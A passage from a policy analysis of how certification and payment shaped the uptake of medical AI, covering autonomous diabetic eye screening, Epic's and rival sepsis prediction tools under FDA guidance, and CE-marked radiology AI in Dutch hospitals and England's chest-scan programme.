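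Authorisation also helped autonomous AI eye exams gain professional support and Medicare payment. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes the steps. The American Diabetes Association supported the exams in its 2020 standards of care. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which grades American health plans, changed its rules so that an AI exam counts towards a plan's score for diabetic eye care. A billing code, CPT 92229, followed in January 2021, and Medicare set a national fee of $45.36. The maker also accepts legal liability by contract, which gives doctors less reason to fear blame for the software's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

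Rivals soon followed, and a 2026 review in Retinal Physician lists three systems with FDA authorisation: LumineticsCore, Eyenuk's EyeArt and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS. Retina Today lists a fourth, Retina-AI Galaxy. In 2024 Digital Diagnostics said LumineticsCore was in roughly 600 American sites, and it has since reported more than 1,000 clinics. Both are the company's own figures for installations, not exams.

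### How many patients get the AI exam

The best study of actual use is Shah, Sokol and colleagues' *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US* (2024). They searched the records of 62 healthcare organisations for the AI exam's billing code and those for other kinds of eye imaging. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) gives the detailed figures.

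Articles about the study quote several percentages for what sounds like the same thing. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* gives both 2.2% and 0.09%, which are both correct but have different denominators.

| Share | Patients or cases counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 209,673 patients with any of the eye imaging codes, 2019–2023 | All 4,959,890 patients with diabetes in the database |
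| 2.2% | 3,440 cases of AI imaging since 2021 | 154,136 cases of eye imaging since 2021 |
| 0.09% | The same 3,440 | Patients with diabetes, on a smaller base of about 3.8 million |

The base of about 3.8 million patients is inferred from the 0.09% figure, since dividing 3,440 by all 4.96 million patients would give 0.07%. The smaller base is probably the patients the organisations saw after the AI code came into force. The 0.09% figure, or roughly one patient in 1,100, is the appropriate measure of uptake among people who might benefit.

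The 4.2% figure, which covers eye imaging of any kind, has already caused confusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a review article, reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients underwent AI-based screening. That is technically true, but the actual share was 0.09%, so a reader who took 4.2% as the AI screening rate would overestimate it nearly fiftyfold.

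AI's share of all diabetic eye exams is probably below 2.2%, because eye specialists often examine a retina without photographing it, and those exams don't appear among the imaging codes. But the database is not nationally representative. More than 80% of the patients who had AI imaging were in the South, so a handful of organisations there may account for most of the use.

Use of AI imaging also barely grew, from 58 per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, remote imaging read by a person rose by 185%.

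A newer study of private insurance claims also finds few eye exams. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023 and reports 14,133 uses of AI software under a list of billing codes that includes the eye exam. Of these, 10,575 were Heartflow-type analyses of coronary arteries. The remaining 3,558 include scans of the liver, lungs and other organs, so the number of eye exams was lower still. Wu and colleagues found roughly 15,000 eye claims in a much larger database, but that is also few for a country with about 38 million diabetics.

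### What a clinic needs to break even

A clinic that buys one of these systems pays for a camera and a software licence however many patients it examines. Each exam then brings in a fee and takes up some staff time. The number of exams it needs each year is

(yearly camera cost + yearly licence) ÷ (fee per exam − staff cost per exam).

Some of the inputs are public, and the others are assumptions.

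| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | $4,000 a year | Top price of $20,000 from KFF Health News, spread over an assumed five years |
| Licence | $10,000 a year | Assumed, since the makers would not disclose prices |
| Staff time | $5 an exam | Assumed: 10 minutes at $30 an hour |
| Medicare fee | $40.28 | National rate for 2023, from Eyes On Eyecare |
| Private fee | $127.81 | Median negotiated rate, from KFF Health News |

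At Medicare's fee, each exam leaves $35.28 after staff costs, so the clinic needs 397 exams a year to break even ($14,000 ÷ $35.28). At the private fee, it needs 114. The licence cost is the least certain input, so the next table varies it.

| Assumed yearly licence | All Medicare | Half Medicare, half private | All private |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 114 | 51 | 33 |
| $10,000 | 397 | 178 | 114 |
| $20,000 | 681 | 304 | 196 |

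Suppose a family doctor has 1,800 patients. About one American in nine has diabetes, so around 200 of those patients would have it. If 60% of them already go to an eye specialist every year, 80 are left. That is too few to cover a $10,000 licence, even if all of them have generous private insurance and agree to the exam. Five such doctors sharing a camera would have about 400 patients without an exam, and at Medicare's fee they would have to examine nearly all of them.

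The case is stronger where fewer patients see a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports yearly exam rates of 30–40% in smaller health systems and among low-income patients in cities. At those rates, the same doctor would have 120 to 140 patients without an exam. But poorer patients are less likely to have the private insurance that pays $127.81.

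Tarzana Treatment Centers, a group of clinics in Southern California, did about 700 AI eye exams in a year, according to KFF Health News. If it received Medicare's fee for every patient, it would make about $10,700 a year with one camera and a $10,000 licence. With a second camera and licence for another site, it would lose about $3,300. The group calls the system a godsend, and its director of operations talks mainly about patients who can't afford to take time off work.

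These sums are incomplete. Stanford's health system took about a year to get the technology through its cybersecurity and IT processes, and that work costs money before the first exam. Insurers may refuse some claims, and some photographs are too poor for the software to read. But a health system with its own eye department also earns money from treating the patients that the AI refers. A manager at Nebraska Medicine, which uses EyeArt, told KFF Health News that the extra screening and referrals help "the camera pay for itself". If an independent practice did the screening, that income would go to whoever treated the referred patients.

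### Why one spread and the other did not

CAD could bring in money far more easily than diabetic eye screening, despite its lower fee. A breast centre with 5,000 Medicare mammograms in 2003 could collect $95,650 (5,000 × $19.13) by running software on images it was already taking, without finding more patients or adding a step for existing ones. A primary care clinic would have to photograph the eyes of about 2,100 people to collect as much at $45.36 an exam. The breast centre also had to pay for the CAD system, so the $95,650 was not all profit.

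The price of the camera may not explain why use of AI imaging stayed flat, because clinics also need a camera for remote imaging that a person reads. Medicare pays less for that service ($17.35 or $29.14 in 2023, depending on who reads the images), yet its use nearly tripled in Shah and colleagues' data. A clinic that sends its photographs to a person avoids the AI licence and the work of connecting new software. It may also belong to a health system that already employs people to read them. The AI exams were heavily concentrated in the South, though, so the flat trend could partly reflect the decisions of a few organisations.

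Habit probably matters too, because primary care doctors are used to referring diabetic patients to an eye specialist. Fewer than a third of federally funded community health centres offer eye care on site, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*. A referral takes a minute and costs the practice nothing, and the practice loses no income if the patient never goes. The AI exam needs a dark room, a camera and a member of staff. By contrast, radiologists who adopted CAD still read mammograms, as they had before.

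Ordinary referral serves patients badly. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which every young person offered an AI exam on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral completed theirs. One of the researchers, Michael Abràmoff, is a director of and investor in Digital Diagnostics. But bias is unlikely to explain a gap of 78 percentage points, and it makes sense that people more often finish an exam when they are already in the building. So low uptake of the AI exam doesn't mean that it has no benefit for patients.

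Shah and colleagues suggest that more awareness would help, though they did not measure it. Lack of awareness seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the technology has been in the American Diabetes Association's standards since 2020, and health plans have a reason to remind doctors about it, as completed exams improve the plans' scores. Some organisations that know about the technology are still moving cautiously. For example, Sutter Health, a large Californian health system, ran a three-month pilot at six sites in 2024, according to Robeznieks (2025), in *Sutter Health's use of AI-enabled cameras gets eye-opening results*.

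Patients seem fairly willing to be screened by AI, which counts against distrust as another possible explanation. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Rustam, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 100 diabetic patients at Johns Hopkins had an AI eye exam and then answered questions about it. Of these patients, 92% were satisfied with the exam and 76% were comfortable with AI as part of an eye exam. But 83% would trust it more with a doctor supervising, and only 31% thought it could replace a visit to the doctor, which is more or less the purpose of an autonomous system. Although 61% liked getting results sooner with AI, 64% preferred a human-led service even if they had to wait longer.

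The survey covered only people who were already patients at an eye clinic, so it missed those who never visit one. None of the reported answers concerns FDA authorisation, but the patients' wish for a doctor's supervision suggests that many look to their doctor for reassurance, and a certificate may not be a good substitute.

Patients' stated trust in AI also seems to be a poor predictor of who gets the exam. In the survey, 25% of Black patients trusted AI results as much as a health professional's, compared with 45% of white and 75% of Hispanic patients, though the groups were small, with only 20 Black patients. Yet in Shah's data, nearly half of the patients who had AI imaging were Black, compared with about a quarter of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. Patients can use only what their clinic offers, so the location of the cameras probably matters more than their opinions of AI.

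Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from Johns Hopkins in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*. They studied 3,745 people with diabetes who came to the university's eye institute between August 2020 and September 2022. Of these, 393 came because an AI exam had found disease or could not give a result, and primary care doctors had referred the other 3,352. Black patients made up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the doctor-referred group. After adjusting for social and medical differences, the researchers still found a link between AI screening and Black patients' attendance (p = 0.02).

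The university's own summary, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), wrongly presents those percentages as the share of Black patients who received a referral with and without AI. Everyone in the study had been referred and had attended the appointment, so the percentages describe the racial make-up of two groups of attenders. Patients who were referred but did not attend were not counted. The clinics with AI cameras may also have had more Black patients to begin with, which statistical adjustment can only partly correct. Leong and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and Abràmoff was again one of the researchers. The study is only weak evidence that AI brought in more Black patients, though it is decent evidence that distrust did not keep them away.

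England lacks several of the American obstacles. Its national screening programme photographs the eyes of 2.2 million people with diabetes each year, and about 83% of those invited attend. The programme already has cameras and staff, patients are used to attending, and family doctors don't have to bill for the screening. Several AI systems have CE marks. Even so, Retinal Physician reports that national programmes have not widely adopted AI, apart from Scotland's, which introduced automated grading in 2011.

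One reason may be that the CE mark doesn't help buyers tell good systems from poor ones. Researchers tested eight CE-marked systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. All eight were good at catching the most dangerous disease, but their false-alarm rates for healthy eyes ranged from 4.3% for the best system to 61.4% for the worst. By the review's estimate, the best would spare human graders about 1.7 million of the 2.2 million yearly screenings, and the worst only 572,000.

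## Sepsis prediction: authorised and unauthorised tools for the same task

Mammography and diabetic eye screening serve different patients in different clinics, so it is hard to separate the effect of certification from other differences. Sepsis prediction allows a closer comparison because companies sell American hospitals both FDA-authorised and unauthorised software for the same task, and a missed case is equally dangerous with either. The best-known tool reached hundreds of hospitals without authorisation.

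Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that doctors often can't tell that sepsis has begun and that federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Hospitals therefore have strong reasons to want a tool that warns them early, whether or not it is authorised.

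### A model inside the records software

Epic Systems sells electronic records software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used at the time of the University of Michigan's article. In 2018 Epic released a sepsis model that runs inside this software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that alerts staff. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula with the same weights at every hospital.

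Epic has given researchers two recent counts of the organisations using its sepsis prediction model. In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were running the first version and 78 were running the second, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, more than 100 organisations still had the first version and 95, with 731 hospitals, were using the second, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

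The organisations using the second version had about eight hospitals each. If those using the first were similar in size, which is a guess, Epic's model was in about 1,500 hospitals, a quarter of the national total. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives the share as more than half, but that figure is probably for Epic's records software as a whole.

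### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the patients' 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, because a warning at that point is little help.

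The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Out of every 1,000 stays, 181 had an alert, and only 22 of those involved sepsis. Another 44 stays involved sepsis but had no alert.

Many of the correct alerts added little because doctors had already given antibiotics on time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

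The model also had an AUROC of 0.63 in the study, which means that it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. MedTech Dive misreported this figure in 2024, writing that the tool correctly predicted the risk of sepsis only 63% of the time. This wording suggests that the tool caught 63% of sepsis cases, but it caught 33%.

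Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when clinicians first acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

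Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65, with wide variation between hospitals.

### The second version

In November 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, a machine-learning tool that health systems can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and ran the first version in the background for comparison. Version 2 did better at every site. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

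The table shows how much version 2 varied between sites at that setting.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

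The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for these patients. If their cases count as misses, version 2 caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan (60% of the remaining 70%).

Two hospitals using the same product could need very different alert settings and get very different numbers of false alarms. A manager couldn't learn this from a national certificate, so each hospital would need to do some local testing even if the FDA had authorised the model.

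Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, did such a test before deciding whether to use version 2. Dutta and colleagues ran the model on 198,494 hospital visits there without showing staff the scores. At the setting that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one case.

Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at Tufts Medical Center in two ways. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The share of positive predictions that were right also fell, from 14.5% to 4%. The second method is closer to what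 a nurse faces, having to decide how to respond to each alert as it arrives.

None of these three studies measured whether version 2 saves lives. Hospitals adopted both versions without evidence that they save lives. They also adopted CAD for mammograms without such evidence, although CAD had the FDA's strictest form of approval.

### The tools that sought authorisation

Prenosis, a smaller company, took its product to the FDA first. The agency granted De Novo authorisation to the company's Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024. MedTech Dive reports that the chief executive said Prenosis had deliberately sought permission before the FDA required it.

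ImmunoScore combines 22 measurements and places the patient in one of four risk categories. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears 1st AI sepsis diagnostic tool* notes that the tool is not an alert system, so it does a slightly different job from Epic's model. Its inputs include blood tests for procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two markers of infection and inflammation, according to *Rethinking sepsis diagnosis with biology-driven insight*, a promotional article in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that doesn't routinely run these tests would have to add them.

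There appears to be no public count of the hospitals that use ImmunoScore. Mercy (2024), a St. Louis health system, announced that it had been one of 10 study sites, but this doesn't show that it uses the tool routinely. Prenosis would have good reason to advertise a customer list as long as Epic's, so the lack of such advertising suggests that it doesn't have one.

Bayesian Health is a closer match for Epic because its software also issues alerts. It has since received FDA clearance too, according to AI CERTs, a training company. AI CERTs also warns that a low predictive value can erode clinicians' trust. No public count exists of the hospitals using Bayesian Health's software either.

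### Why the FDA considers a sepsis alert a device

Epic's model uses ordinary patient records and sends its output to clinicians, so it resembles the decision support software that Congress excluded from the device rules in 2016. To be exempt, software must pass all four parts of a legal test. The table applies each part to a sepsis alert, based on the FDA's January 2026 guidance.

| Exempt software must | A sepsis alert |
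|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from devices | Can pass if it uses occasional readings, but hourly heart-rate data would count as a pattern |
| Display or analyse medical information | Passes if it uses ordinary patient records |
| Support a clinician's decision with recommendations | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
| Let the clinician check the basis for each recommendation | Fails, because an emergency leaves too little time to check |

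The last part matters most here because the FDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, and expects it to be worse when people are in a hurry.

In September 2022, the FDA's final guidance on clinical decision support software listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a medical device. An earlier draft had distinguished software that "drives" a decision from software that merely "informs" one. The final guidance dropped that approach and ruled out exemption for anything meant to support time-critical decisions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). MedTech Dive reported at the time that the regulatory status of such predictive tools had previously been unclear, and that neither Epic's sepsis tool nor a rival from Cerner, another records company, had FDA clearance.

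In January 2025 the FDA rejected two formal petitions against the guidance, according to Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025). A year later the agency loosened some of the positions it had defended, as Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* notes.

The 2026 revision changed little for sepsis alerts, however. The FDA moved its objection to time-critical software from the third part of the test to the fourth, so a sepsis alert still fails. The new enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation doesn't help, because it applies only to software that passes the rest of the test. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* adds that the agency could later reconsider that discretion.

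According to its own examples, the FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from ordinary data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight. Sepsis alerts also need oversight under this distinction, because they are useful only if they come hours before the patient becomes seriously ill.

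On the FDA's reading, a company that sells sepsis alerts without authorisation is selling a non-compliant tool. But the guidance is not legally binding, and a company could argue that predicting sepsis is different from diagnosing it. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, told MedTech Dive that people did distinguish between the two, and were unsure before the 2022 guidance whether software that only predicts sepsis counted as a device. Epic declined to comment on the guidance.

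### A rule with little visible enforcement

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules, expected the agency to apply the 2022 guidance to software already on sale. The FDA told MedTech Dive only that it had discretion over when to act.

By mid-2024 there was no public record of the FDA penalising a hospital for using an uncleared sepsis tool, or of a hospital turning one off because of the guidance. Epic's customer counts show that its model was widely used in 2025, almost three years after the FDA listed sepsis alerts as devices. The agency may have raised the matter with companies privately, but even if it did, hundreds of hospitals kept their alerts.

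Weak enforcement puts companies that comply at a disadvantage. Prenosis had to pay for studies and an application, while Epic could sell a rival product without either. Suchi Saria, the chief executive of Bayesian Health, hoped that the 2022 guidance would change this. She told MedTech Dive that hospitals struggled to adopt sepsis tools with confidence because they couldn't judge their quality, and that FDA review would help good products spread. She also conceded that review could delay products from reaching the market. This concession is more credible than her argument for review, in which she had a commercial interest.

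Thompson thought that companies selling to several hospitals would have to comply, but that the FDA might leave alone a tool that a hospital had built for itself, because the agency has long avoided regulating the practice of medicine. Version 2 of Epic's model falls between these two cases, since Epic designs it but a hospital can train it on its own patients' data.

### Where hospitals get their predictive models

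Government survey data suggest that many hospitals use the predictive AI their records company provides. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records software in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 80% had models from the company that supplied their records software, 52% had models from another company, and 50% had built some themselves. Roughly 57% of all hospitals therefore had a model from their records supplier.

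These figures cover far more than sepsis. The survey counted older statistical models as well as machine learning, and the fastest growth was in billing and scheduling, which need no FDA authorisation. But about nine in ten users had models that predict inpatient risks, and the survey gives sepsis as an example of such a risk. Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, though the figures are weighted to correct for this.

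Of the hospitals that used the market-leading records software, almost certainly Epic, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Some of that gap must come from size and money, because hospitals in larger groups were also far more likely to have predictive AI than independent ones (86% against 37%).

Many hospitals also test their models, so they can judge quality without a certificate. In 2024, 71% of hospitals that used predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for accuracy on their own data, but only 41% of the independent hospitals among them had done so. A trustworthy certificate would be most useful to independent hospitals, because they are the least likely to check models themselves.

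### Explaining the gap

The best explanation for the success of Epic's model is that it came with software hospitals already had. They didn't need a new supplier or a connection between two companies' systems, and the data were already in place. A hospital that wanted ImmunoScore had to arrange all of this and possibly add blood tests.

The slow move to version 2 also suggests that convenience matters a lot. In May 2025, two and a half years after version 2 came out, more organisations still used version 1, which was clearly worse. Hospitals did not have to wait for the FDA to review the update. But to switch, Mass General Brigham, for example, had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits. Certification may well delay updates, as makers complain, but hospitals were slow to adopt this one without it.

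Epic also had a head start, releasing its first version nearly six years before ImmunoScore was authorised. That can't explain the whole difference in uptake, since version 2 was in 731 hospitals within 33 months of its release, and ImmunoScore has now had 32 months since authorisation. This comparison favours Epic, though, because many of those hospitals were probably replacing the first version and already had staff used to sepsis alerts.

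Price may also matter, but its effect cannot be estimated without public prices for the two products. A hospital that gets a model from its existing supplier avoids a separate purchase, which can take months of committee meetings even when the product is cheap.

Certification seems to have had little effect on hospitals' choices. By 2025, hundreds of them were running a new version of Epic's model that was also unauthorised. If many hospitals had insisted on certification, use of the model should have fallen after September 2022, or once an authorised alternative arrived in 2024. Authorisation had opened the way to insurance payment for Heartflow, but hospitals had a reason to use sepsis software even without a fee for each patient, because federal agencies were already judging them on sepsis.

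The result could have been different if the FDA had ordered Epic to stop selling its alerts until it had authorisation. Hospitals could then have bought only authorised tools, and use would probably have dropped sharply at first, because no authorised product was ready to replace Epic's in 2022. Removing the first version might not have hurt patients much, given how many cases it missed at Michigan. Removing version 2 would be harder to justify on those grounds.

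Bayesian Health could provide a better test of whether hospitals value a certificate. It had a sepsis alert platform in 2022, before its clearance, so counting its hospitals before and after clearance would show whether more signed up. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of clearance from that of any extra marketing that came with it.

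## CE-marked radiology software in Dutch and English hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA authorisation. In European radiology, by contrast, hospitals can choose from about 200 AI products with a CE mark, but most of these products seem to have few customers. Researchers in the Netherlands and England have recorded what slows the uptake of these tools after certification.

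### Dutch radiology departments

The Netherlands has 69 hospital organisations. Each spring from 2020 to 2022, researchers asked a contact person, usually a radiologist, at as many of them as they could reach which AI products the department used on patients. They counted only products on a public register of CE-marked software, so every tool they counted had a certificate (van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*).

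| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that replied | 43 | 36 | 33 |
| Departments using AI | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| As a share of those that replied | 33% | 53% | 70% |
| As a share of all 69 | 20% | 28% | 33% |
| Different products in use | 7 | 18 | 34 |
| Installations | 19 | 38 | 68 |

The 70% for 2022 overstates national use, because departments without AI tended to stop replying after the first year. The 33% is a minimum, calculated by counting every organisation that didn't reply as a non-user. The true share could be as high as 86% if all 36 of those organisations used AI, but it is probably much nearer the minimum. Use almost certainly grew, since the number of users rose by nine while the number of replies fell by ten.

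Larger hospitals were well ahead in using AI, even though all the hospitals could buy the same certified products. In 2022, at least 18 of the 32 academic and teaching hospitals used AI, compared with at least five of the 37 general hospitals, but only 11 general hospitals replied.

The register listed 202 products in July 2022, and the departments that replied were using 34 of them, or 17%. Some of the other 168 must have had customers abroad or in Dutch hospitals that didn't reply, but even the 34 averaged only two installations each. Dutch companies sold 13 products, about 6% of the number on the register, but accounted for 18 of the 68 installations, or 26% (the paper gives 29%, apparently in error). A CE mark is equally valid wherever the maker is based, so local contacts and support probably explain the difference.

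Van Leeuwen's team also asked an open question about obstacles to buying, validating and installing AI. In 2022, 15 respondents mentioned cost or lack of budget and 14 mentioned IT and integration. Mentions of legal issues fell from six in 2020 to three in 2022, while mentions of lack of validation rose from six to nine. Because fewer people replied in 2022, the share of respondents mentioning lack of validation rose more steeply, from 14% to 27%. The numbers are small, and the mix of respondents had changed.

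A growing share of respondents complained that nobody had properly validated these tools, even though every product on the register had passed whatever assessment its CE mark required. This casts some doubt on the idea that certification builds confidence.

By 2022, six departments had stopped using seven products in total, roughly one for every ten still in use. Van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute this to lack of budget or disappointing experiences. Only 13 respondents knew of money set aside for radiology AI in the coming year.

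The survey shows that companies still had to do most of the work of winning a customer after their product was certified. It can't show how long certification took, or which products never reached the market because of it.

### Surveys since 2022

The newest Dutch figures come from a survey of all types of hospital AI by the consultancy M&I Partners. According to ICT&health's *AI readiness Dutch hospitals still in infancy, but focus grows* (2025), the average hospital had five AI applications running, two of which had proved their worth. Half the hospitals used AI on a limited scale, and only one used it on a large scale. The most common weaknesses were staff knowledge (51% of hospitals), data management (45%), money (45%) and the capacity to make changes (43%).

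In the same survey, the figure for diagnostic AI in radiology is 68%. Use may have doubled since 2022, if the right comparison is with 33% of all organisations, or hardly changed, if it is with 70% of respondents. Which comparison is right depends on how many hospitals without AI answered. The average of five applications, which now includes tools for transcribing and summarising, doesn't suggest rapid growth.

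The supply of products has also levelled off. *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*, published in July 2025, reports 213 products in the register, up from 202 in 2022. In *Radiologie-AI anno 2025*, an article for Dutch radiologists, van Leeuwen (2025) writes that the number of companies is falling, mostly through takeovers. She concludes that a company needs capital, a strong brand and the ability to operate at scale, as well as an approved product.

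Van Leeuwen also describes a shift from single products to platforms, which connect to a hospital's systems once and then run AI tools from several makers. In 2022 only four Dutch organisations reported using a platform. A hospital's platform now largely determines which tools it can easily add, so a certified product that is not on it is at a disadvantage, much as Epic's rivals were in sepsis prediction.

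For Europe as a whole, *Impact of AI on radiology* reports a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology. About 26% had never used an AI tool. Of the 421 who had, 53% were satisfied with how certified tools performed and 12% were dissatisfied. People who care about AI are more likely to answer such a survey, so use among all members is probably lower.

Only 110 respondents, about a quarter of those who used certified tools, knew both the tool's risk class and the rules on monitoring it after sale. A radiologist who doesn't know a tool's class can't be relying much on the details of its certification. They may assume someone else in the hospital has checked.

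### The evidence behind the CE mark

EU law requires a maker to have clinical evidence before a product can carry the CE mark, but that evidence isn't public. This makes the product hard to check, and a hospital mostly has to rely on journal papers. In 2020, 64 of 100 CE-marked radiology products had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, according to van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*.

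Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for 173 products on the market in March 2023, in a paper whose main title is also *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. They graded each study on a six-level scale. Level 1 covers whether the software is technically sound or could be useful, and level 2 covers whether it is accurate on its own. Level 3 covers whether it changes a radiologist's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, and level 5 whether patients do better. Level 6 covers costs and benefits to society.

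| Best published evidence | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% |
| Levels 1–2 | 18% | 35% |
| Levels 3–6 | 18% | 31% |

A much larger share of CE-marked radiology products now has published evidence, partly because the products have been on sale for longer. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with any published evidence rose from 39% to 81%. These products could carry a CE mark for years before anyone published evidence about them.

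Only 45% of the newer studies were independent of the maker, compared with 49% in the earlier review, and only 16% followed patients forward in time. The top group in the table is also less impressive than it sounds, because a study can reach level 3 by showing that radiologists read a set of old scans more accurately with the software, without showing that any patient benefited.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* looked at how much makers disclose about 14 products in Class IIb, the second-highest EU risk class. Some had no entry in the EU's device database. One was a chest X-ray tool from Annalise.ai that detects 124 findings, for which the researchers found three publications. A hospital considering it would want to know how it performs on the findings that matter locally, and three papers are unlikely to cover all 124.

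These gaps help explain the Dutch worry about validation. A notified body may have seen good evidence for a product, but radiologists can't read that evidence or use it to compare products.

### England's chest-scan programme

In June 2023 NHS England announced £21 million for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans, mainly to diagnose lung cancer faster. The money went to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups of NHS trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals). Evaluators count 66 trusts in the programme, just over half of England's acute trusts, while NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page gives 64.

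The evaluators followed ten of the networks, three of them closely. They interviewed staff and suppliers, sat in on 57 meetings and other sessions, and read 166 documents. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues describe the buying process in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, and Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*.

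Before it could bid for the £21 million, a supplier had to join a national purchasing framework, which meant showing that it met the MHRA's requirements for medical devices and rules on data protection and cybersecurity. A company without a certificate could not compete. As with Heartflow and American insurers, certification helped by giving a maker access to money.

Each network then received between four and nine bids. A panel of radiologists, IT specialists, managers and others scored the bids, with quality worth 40% to 80% of the marks and price 20% to 50%. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and all of them had met the regulatory requirements. Only two won contracts, one from six networks and the other from three, while the tenth network was still deciding.

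Some panel members told the evaluators they weren't confident they could tell the bids apart. Suppliers had sent so much technical material that panels risked missing important details, and few bids took account of the local IT systems described in the specification. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped.

Signing contracts was harder than expected. In every network, losing suppliers asked for feedback, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign for their member trusts. Some appointed a lead trust whose contract the others adopted, while in other networks each trust arranged its own contract.

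After that, each trust had to connect the AI to its radiology software. Trusts in the same network often used different systems, so staff and suppliers had to repeat the work. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to standardise, which delayed this tool but should make the next one easier to install.

Trusts also needed approval from their own clinical safety and data protection staff, and they had to train everyone who would see the results. Several first ran the software in "shadow mode", in which it processed real scans but its output did not affect care.

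### Where the time went

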